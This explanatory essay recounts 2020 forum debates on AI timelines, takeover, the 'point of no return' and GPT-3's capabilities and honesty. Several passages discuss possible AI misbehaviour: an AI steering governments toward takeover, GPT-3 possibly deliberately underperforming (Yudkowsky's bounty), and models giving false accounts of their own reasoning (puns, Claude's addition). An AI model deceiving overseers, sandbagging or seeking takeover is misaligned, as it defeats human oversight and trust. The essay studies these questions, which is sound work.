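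The commenter SDM put the chance before 2030 at only 5%. SDM expected a scaled-up GPT to master language but saw long-term planning and the discovery of new kinds of action as separate problems, each perhaps as hard as language. Kokotajlo replied that simple extrapolation suggested that within three years there would be a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3, performing at human level on almost all text-based tasks. GPT-4, the largest model known three years later, had used less than a tenth of that computation. SDM answered that even a model that good would not be an agent, so Kokotajlo needed a further argument that planning would come with scale.

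Another reader proposed a bet at odds halfway between the two forecasts. SDM would pay $78 if such AI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it did not. SDM accepted. Kokotajlo said that for him the bet amounted to a 61% chance of losing $22 and a 39% chance of gaining nothing, because he would have little use for money if he won.

### The point of no return

That remark reflected a different idea of which date matters. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argued that people trying to reduce the risk should plan around the day they lose most of their ability to do so, which could be years before an AI controls anything. They might lose it, for example, when a company is about to deploy a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align and competitors are close behind. Or persuasive AI could split the public into hostile camps that can no longer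 think clearly about the risk. Someone who spends the remaining years earning a credential may finish too late to help.

A critic later objected that the point of no return is not a fact about the world alone, because when it becomes too late depends on what one can do. For example, a falling ball passes its point of no return when it is moving too fast for the net to catch, so one cannot use that point to decide how strong a net to buy. The critic also thought that influence is lost gradually, and that a pessimist should think most of it is already gone. Kokotajlo agreed that the point is relative to a particular group, and said he had meant the loss of whatever influence that group still has. This answers the charge that the idea is confused, but the date is still hard to forecast because a new law or a better alignment method could move it.

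In *How can I bet on short timelines*, he put the probability that the point of no return would come by 2030 at about 50%. Money would be worth nothing to him after that, so he would rather take out a cheap loan than win any bet that paid later. He wanted knowledge and help instead. He suggested offering capable people a trade in which they would act on his timelines for five years and he would then act on theirs.

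Andy Jones replied that the real problem was leverage, because lenders will advance little more than a borrower can put up as security. Borrowers usually get around this by finding investors to share the risk. For Kokotajlo, those investors would be charitable funders, who would want a plan for reducing the danger. Jones added that if Kokotajlo could not convince them, the plan probably needed more work.

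In the same discussion, Kokotajlo had asked for any way to multiply his savings by ten. In another answer, a commenter considered buying shares in Nvidia, then worth about $360 billion, but thought they had less than a 15% chance of rising sixfold within the decade. By October 2025 the company was worth $5 trillion, about 14 times as much.

### When expensive AI would matter

Kokotajlo also wondered whether the price of running an AI could delay its effects. In *If GPT-6 is human-level AGI but costs $200 per page of output*, he imagined a language model that could write proofs, code and strategic advice about as good as the best on the internet, but needed a giant computing cluster to run. He suspected the world would change drastically even before the price fell.

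The first answer was that $200 is cheap, because a mathematician who earns $100,000 a year and publishes 100 pages costs $1,000 a page. Kokotajlo conceded that perhaps he should have said $2,000. Another answer was that someone would retrain the model with reinforcement learning to act as an agent, which is broadly what developers later did.

A more serious objection was that the model Kokotajlo described would be superintelligent, since no person matches the best experts at everything, and that weaker systems would have transformed the world before it existed. On this view, an expensive AI changes little until its price falls, and the delay makes things safer because people gain experience with the AI. Kokotajlo accepted that the delay would help but doubted that it would be long enough. Prices usually take at least a year to fall tenfold, and he guessed that even if the model cost $20,000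 a page, within two years it would be too late to change course.

Kokotajlo extended the argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, posted on 29 December 2020. Forecasters often date transformative AI by its effect on world economic output. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo thought the point of no return could easily come before AI had either effect on output. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to build factories, get past regulators and make AI cheaper than workers. But a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to steer a government, and an unaligned AI might only need to persuade people in power to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers.

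Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled much of the Americas, but he thought growth in world output did not speed up noticeably until the nineteenth century. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the dates, citing figures in which the world's population was already growing by 0.18% a year around 1700, twice the earlier rate. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than the world total, but thought most of his argument survived. He was right, because the argument requires only a delay between an AI being able to do something and the effect appearing in economic data. The colonial example adds little to the argument, as he partly acknowledged by warning against relying on such analogies.

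### Calculating a date

The most detailed forecast of 2020 came from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. In September, Cotra (2020) shared it in *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked the forum for comments. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it.

The calculation begins with the computing power of the human brain. Cotra added a factor of ten because artificial networks may be less efficient, and converted the result into a number of parameters. Scaling laws then give the number of training examples such a network would need. The cost of each example depends on what she called the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. In outline:

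training computation = computation per second × number of examples × seconds per example

For GPT-3 the horizon is a single token, which takes a person about a quarter of a second to read. For learning how to learn a new skill, the horizon might be several days, or about 100,000 times longer, and training would then take about 100,000 times more compute. Cotra was also very uncertain about the number of parameters. Her 80% range ran from 3 × 10¹¹, about twice the size of GPT-3, to 10¹⁸.

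She combined these ranges with forecasts that algorithms would improve, spending would rise and chip prices would fall tenfold every eight or nine years. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and she gave it roughly a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. A reviewer on LessWrong compared the report to a climate model, because a reader who disagreed with an assumption could change it and see how the date moved.

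Finnveden approached the question through GPT-3's test scores. He plotted them against loss rather than model size, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed. He then extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used the scaling laws to work out how much it would cost to reach each loss.

Finnveden wrote that near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3, at a cost of about $1 billion. More likely than not, 100,000 to a million times as much would be enough, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better software and cheaper chips might reduce that to between $1 billion and $10 billion within ten years. Finnveden thought a model that good could take over much customer service and routine office work, but probably not most of the economy.

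His curves neared the top at a model size close to Cotra's median for the number of parameters, and he counted this as some evidence for her figure. The evidence is limited because the tests consist of short tasks. They don't measure horizon length, which could change the compute needed for training by a factor of 100,000.

### Later forecasts

In August 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. She and Kokotajlo compared views in November 2023 in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue with Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Asked how long it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people could do entirely remotely in 2023, Kokotajlo gave a median of 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

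Horizon length was one reason for the gap. Kokotajlo suggested that a model might need 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment but only 100 million examples of tasks lasting a million seconds. If a moment is about a second, the two kinds of training involve the same amount of experience, so adding the long tasks would double the total amount of training instead of multiplying it by a million. Cotra had come to agree with much of this. She now thought that language models plus a lot of tinkering were the default route, and counted Kokotajlo among the few people whose recorded views in 2020 had been more accurate than hers. She added that in 2020 she had also expected more powerful products by the time she was writing.

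Kokotajlo admitted a mistake much like Jones's. He had assumed that if a fast route to general intelligence existed, at least one laboratory would pursue it "with gusto". He now thought the main constraint over the next five years might well be the companies' conviction and the tedious work of making systems reliable. Kokotajlo and Cotra still disagreed about the overhang. Both thought companies could train much larger models by buying more chips, until the chip industry could no longer keep up. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before that point, while Cotra thought it would more likely come afterwards.

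In September 2025 Kokotajlo, who had since left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, said in an interview that general intelligence could arrive by 2029. In January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that he now expected it to take longer.

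## What GPT-3's answers revealed, and what alignment researchers should do

Forum members argued about what GPT-3 could do with a better prompt, and whether the reasons it gave for an answer had anything to do with how it produced the answer. A sample of its text could not settle either question, because it shows only what the model writes after one particular prompt.

### A bullet without gravity

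In July the alignment researcher TurnTrout interviewed GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, with the model playing Stephen Hawking. One problem was about a bullet fired straight up, with no air resistance, in a world where gravity disappears some time after the shot. GPT-3 correctly answered that the bullet would never come back if gravity lasted three seconds, but it gave the same answer when gravity lasted five minutes. TurnTrout told it that the second answer was wrong and restated the problem, and GPT-3 then answered that the bullet would fall. When TurnTrout asked how long gravity would have to last for the bullet to fall, GPT-3 answered about two minutes.

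That is a good estimate. The bullet returns only if gravity lasts long enough to stop it rising, and two minutes of gravity slows it by about 1,180 metres per second, roughly the speed of a bullet from a fast modern rifle. But GPT-3 then said that with three minutes of gravity the bullet would never come back, which contradicts the estimate.

One commenter thought GPT-3 merely associated gravity with falling and, with so few possible answers, would sometimes be right by luck. This is a fair objection to the corrected five-minute answer, since TurnTrout had just ruled out the alternative, but it does not explain the two-minute figure. Another commenter suspected GPT-3 was paraphrasing physics answers from the web. TurnTrout replied that it also handled situations nobody was likely to have written about, such as the clouds over New York turning to lead.

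Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined reasoning. One commenter admitted that each time GPT-3 passed a test, they decided the test had needed only pattern-matching. They suggested that sceptics name in advance the simplest problem that would change their minds. TurnTrout offered two criteria: small changes to a question should change the answer in the right way, and the answer should take several steps to reach. GPT-3's performance on the bullet problem was mixed by those criteria. A reader later gave the problem to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which calculated when the bullet would stop rising and got both the three-second and the five-minute case right, despite several arithmetic errors.

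### Why failures proved little

Gwern's rule was that samples can prove that a model has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. A failure may be due to a bad prompt, too few examples or bad luck. GPT-3 cannot revise a token after writing it, so one unlucky choice can ruin the rest of the output.

The style of a prompt matters because GPT-3 continues text in the same style. Gwern found that spelling mistakes in a prompt led to more spelling mistakes. One reader asked AI Dungeon how many cookies are on four plates with two on each, and needed about 20 attempts to get eight. Another put the textbook-style heading "Exercise 11" above the same question and got the right answer with no other preparation.

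Tokens cause a different kind of failure. GPT-3 receives each token as a single unit, without its letters, so nothing in the input shows that "knead" sounds like "need". The tokenizer may also split long numbers in inconsistent places, which makes it hard to line up their digits. Matt Brockman found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved several-fold when he put commas in the numbers.

Gwern's rule is sound, but it makes the model's failures too easy to excuse, since one can always imagine a better prompt. A single success doesn't quite prove knowledge when a guess has a good chance of being right. The model's success rate is more informative. One commenter imagined a model that, when asked about gravity, gives Einstein's theory one time in ten, Newton's two times in ten and nonsense otherwise. Asking whether such a model simply "knows" Einstein's theory makes little sense.

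### Marcus and Davis's tests

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. OpenAI had put off their requests for access, and in their article *GPT-3, Bloviator* they called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts for them in August 2020. Marcus and Davis (2020) listed all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

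They also warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, and thrown out the ones it answered reasonably, without recording how many. The list shows that GPT-3 could fail at common sense in many ways, but not how often it would fail on ordinary questions.

In one prompt, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it without being able to smell it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis commented that GPT-3 seemed to treat grape juice as a poison. But the prompt reads like the start of a story about a poisoning, since there is otherwise little reason to mention the cold, so GPT-3 may have been predicting the story rather than the effects of grape juice.

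The tests also support Gwern's point about sampling. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most likely token and once with some randomness. Among the first 45 tests on the list, GPT-3 succeeded in 14 of 23 without randomness and 2 of 22 with it. The way the prompts were selected probably explains part of the gap, because AI Dungeon also picks tokens at random, and only prompts that it had got wrong stayed on the list.

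Two years later Scott Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and got four right answers. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that retesting only the failures can show improvement but not decline. They ran 80 prompts themselves and counted 40 successes (50%), compared with 45% in 2020. GPT-3 now gave a wrong answer to a sum it had previously got right, which was how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join.

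The comparison understates the progress, though, because the 2020 total includes runs without randomness, while the 2022 test used only random ones. The 22 random runs among those first 45 tests covered 21 different prompts. With a similar amount of randomness, the newer model succeeded on 8 of those prompts, and the original on 2.

### Puns and honesty

A further problem is that a model may invent the reasons it gives for its answers. *How "honest" is GPT-3?* (abramdemski, 2020) discusses a conversation in which Gwern asked GPT-3 for cat puns. GPT-3 offered "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?", which is not a pun. Its explanation, that one could replace the word "fish" with "cats", was wrong in much the same way.

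abramdemski saw three possible explanations:

1. GPT-3 is bad at making puns and, separately, bad at explaining them. The explanations have no connection with how it made the puns, so it is not yet capable enough for "honest" to mean anything.
2. It has one poor understanding of puns and uses it for both tasks. In that case its explanations are honest, as far as its understanding goes.
3. It understands puns well but deliberately explains them badly, in imitation of people who do.

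His own guess was the first. The third was a small version of Paul Christiano's earlier worry that an AI might use its knowledge of the world to work out which answers people will find plausible instead of which are true.

He proposed training GPT-3 further on puns alone until it made better ones, then testing whether it also explained them better. If it did, that would suggest that both tasks draw on the same understanding, which would count against the first explanation. The result would not show that GPT-3 was honest, because a model that hides its understanding would also draw on the same understanding for both tasks.

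Gwern tried a simpler test, giving GPT-3 a prompt with three well-explained puns and asking it to explain more, beginning with a joke that Adult Swim, the television channel that shows *Rick and Morty*, calls its physical shops "Brick and Morty". He concluded that GPT-3 "fails abysmally" and does not understand puns, probably because of its tokens. Most of the explanations were nonsense, but one correctly connected "brick and mortar" with the name of the show, and another, for the old joke about a door that is "ajar", mentioned both the jar and the open door. By Gwern's own rule, these two should count as some evidence of understanding, though the second explanation may have been in GPT-3's training text.

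Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested that GPT-3 might write badly when playing an AI because most text attributed to an AI is bad. Gwern had wondered about this too, but he noticed no difference in quality when a prompt mentioned an AI. He guessed that the training text contained few real conversations with chatbots and many fictional ones, in which the AI speaks well.

None of this could settle abramdemski's question, because a bad pun followed by a bad explanation fits all three possibilities. He had said that answering it would probably require access to the network's parameters, which only OpenAI had.

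### The $1,000 bounty

Yudkowsky raised a similar question that July about a scene Arthur Breitman had played in AI Dungeon. In the scene, a teacher tries to show a character called John how to tell whether a row of parentheses is balanced, meaning that each opening parenthesis has a matching closing one, but John keeps making mistakes. Yudkowsky wrote that this might be the first case of an AI "pretending to be stupider than it is". After a struggling pupil has given several wrong answers, the most likely continuation is another wrong answer. Yudkowsky offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could show definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" held back in that scene, and expected nobody to claim the money.

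Several commenters objected to calling this pretence. One argued that real pretence would mean writing a less likely continuation to serve some other goal, whereas writing a weak pupil who fails is simply good prediction. Another thought it was still worth knowing whether the model had worked out the right answer and then changed it, or had never worked it out.

The evidence favoured the second possibility. By one reader's count John got 18 of 32 answers right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 30% of the time. The teacher had also made a mistake, which Breitman edited out. Another reader replaced the pupil with a mathematician or a programming console, which would naturally give correct answers, and GPT-3 still mostly failed. It did have some of the skill, since it got four short examples right when one user gave it a plain prompt. Brockman found that it could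 repair parentheses in code such as f(f(f(x))) but not in rows of bare parentheses, and guessed that it was bad at counting.

A commenter suggested a better test, which was to put the same problem to a clever character and a stupid one, and compare the probability GPT-3 assigned to the correct answer in each case. A large difference would show that the model can do more than the stupid character does, but it would not show what happened inside the network, which is what Yudkowsky had asked.

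The discussion records no claim from OpenAI. One commenter was 99% sure that nobody had the tools to look inside the network and tell.

### Later evidence on honesty

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. With the most helpful prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, presumably because they were better at reproducing what people commonly write. So a model can become less truthful as its predictions improve, without any intention to deceive. But the test only compares answers with the facts, and doesn't show whether a model had the right answer available.

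In 2025, researchers at Anthropic came closer to what abramdemski wanted when they traced some of the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much later language model. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of internal features to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to find its last digit, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it incorrectly described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This resembles abramdemski's first possibility, in that the model had learned to add and had separately learned how people explain addition, though it was good at both. This was one model on one kind of task, so it does not show which of his explanations was right for GPT-3 and puns.

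### Were researchers preparing for the wrong machine?

People were already using GPT-3, and some forum members thought alignment research could offer little help with its hidden abilities and invented reasons. One commenter on Jones's post complained that a lot of safety work seemed designed for a hypothetical kind of AI rather than the kind companies were building.

Before GPT-3, the writer orthonormal had thought transformative AI was one or two conceptual breakthroughs away. In a July 2020 post, orthonormal wrote that the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested that there might be none left, and that networks of this design would pass through something like stages of development as they grew. If so, researchers needed to work much harder on aligning GPT-3's successors.

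TurnTrout gave four reasons why someone might reasonably continue with other work:

- They think aligning AI built with present methods is so hopeless that they should plan for the case where advanced AI takes a long time.
- They would be much less productive in a new area.
- They doubt that present methods will lead to general intelligence.
- They see no clear projects to join.

On the second point, he imagined someone whose productivity falls to 60% of its former level after switching. If each kind of research is useless when the other kind of AI arrives, and the two are otherwise equally valuable, this person should switch only if they think present methods have more than a 62.5% chance of leading to general intelligence. GPT-3 could therefore change a researcher's forecast a good deal without giving them a reason to change jobs. The fourth reason was the easiest to address, because a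 laboratory could create the projects.

Another commenter asked what would have happened if a small organisation had set out in 2010 to align the best AI of that year. Early results might have attracted talent and money that it could have used when neural networks became dominant. But most of the work would probably have produced nothing useful, and by 2015 the organisation might have been a laughing stock. Someone replied that it could at least have built datasets of human preferences, which stay useful when methods change.

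### Aligning GPT-3 itself

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in July that poor alignment was already limiting GPT-3's usefulness. For example, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers, but users had to put several solved sums in the prompt to make it do so reliably. The model already had the ability, and the difficulty was getting it to do what the user wanted. If Wentworth was right, companies had a commercial reason to work on at least part of the alignment problem.

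Christiano, who led a team at OpenAI, made a related argument in October when he advertised for engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3. He thought GPT-3 was similar enough to a general AI built with present methods that his team could study the main problems without relying on speculative analogies. OpenAI was also selling access to the model, and customers would be better off with one that tried to help them than with one that predicted internet text. He described aligning GPT-3 as the real problem, not a warm-up. His team planned to train models on people's judgements of the models' output, then extend the method to tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, such as summarising more text than a person has time to read.

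OpenAI published a direct test of Wentworth's claim in March 2022. To make InstructGPT, it hired about 40 people to write examples of good answers and rank answers from the model. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, trained a second network to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to make the model produce answers that this network scored highly. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to the original's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the original's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT's additional training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

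These results strongly support Wentworth, at least for the everyday requests that customers sent, and show that careful prompting had gotten users only part of what they wanted. They are weaker evidence about honesty. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but its training rewarded whatever the raters preferred. Where raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, the same method could produce the behaviour Christiano and abramdemski worried about. Christiano's plan to help people judge harder tasks was meant to address this problem.

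### Whether talking or building added to the danger

Members also worried that their own discussion could do harm. When a reader said he would share Jones's post on Hacker News and elsewhere, another objected that it in effect tried to persuade OpenAI's rivals to compete with it, and that OpenAI was more altruistic than most laboratories. Jones replied that executives at Google and DeepMind would hardly need a forum post to wonder why a competitor had something they lacked, because everyone could already see the evidence from the API. Habryka decided to promote the post on LessWrong because he thought that a clear account would help people concerned about safety coordinate, and that the post had already spread too widely for his decision to add much risk.

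The same issue came up with higher stakes when the alignment researcher adamShimi asked whether OpenAI's work was increasing the danger from AI. One commenter thought it probably was not. They argued that if OpenAI spent as much as it could on computation now, there would be less room for a sudden jump later, and that other companies would build large models within a few years anyway because they worked better. adamShimi pointed out that the first argument assumes progress slows before AI reaches human level, and that otherwise OpenAI has only brought the dangerous moment closer.

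Gwern thought a delay of a few years mattered a great deal. He argued that many organisations could have trained large image-recognition networks years before 2012, but nobody did until the hardware was cheap enough for a few enthusiasts. For people who expected general intelligence within a decade or so, a few years would be a large share of the time left. The commenter answered that the delay would still be too short to make much difference to alignment research, and that it would be better for OpenAI to get there in 2024 than for someone else to in 2026.

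This last argument depends on OpenAI being an unusually careful developer. At the end of December 2020, Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 project, left OpenAI with several colleagues. When adamShimi asked whether this changed anything, the commenter said no, because Amodei was clearly not opposed to building larger models. The group founded Anthropic in 2021 and later trained its own large language models.
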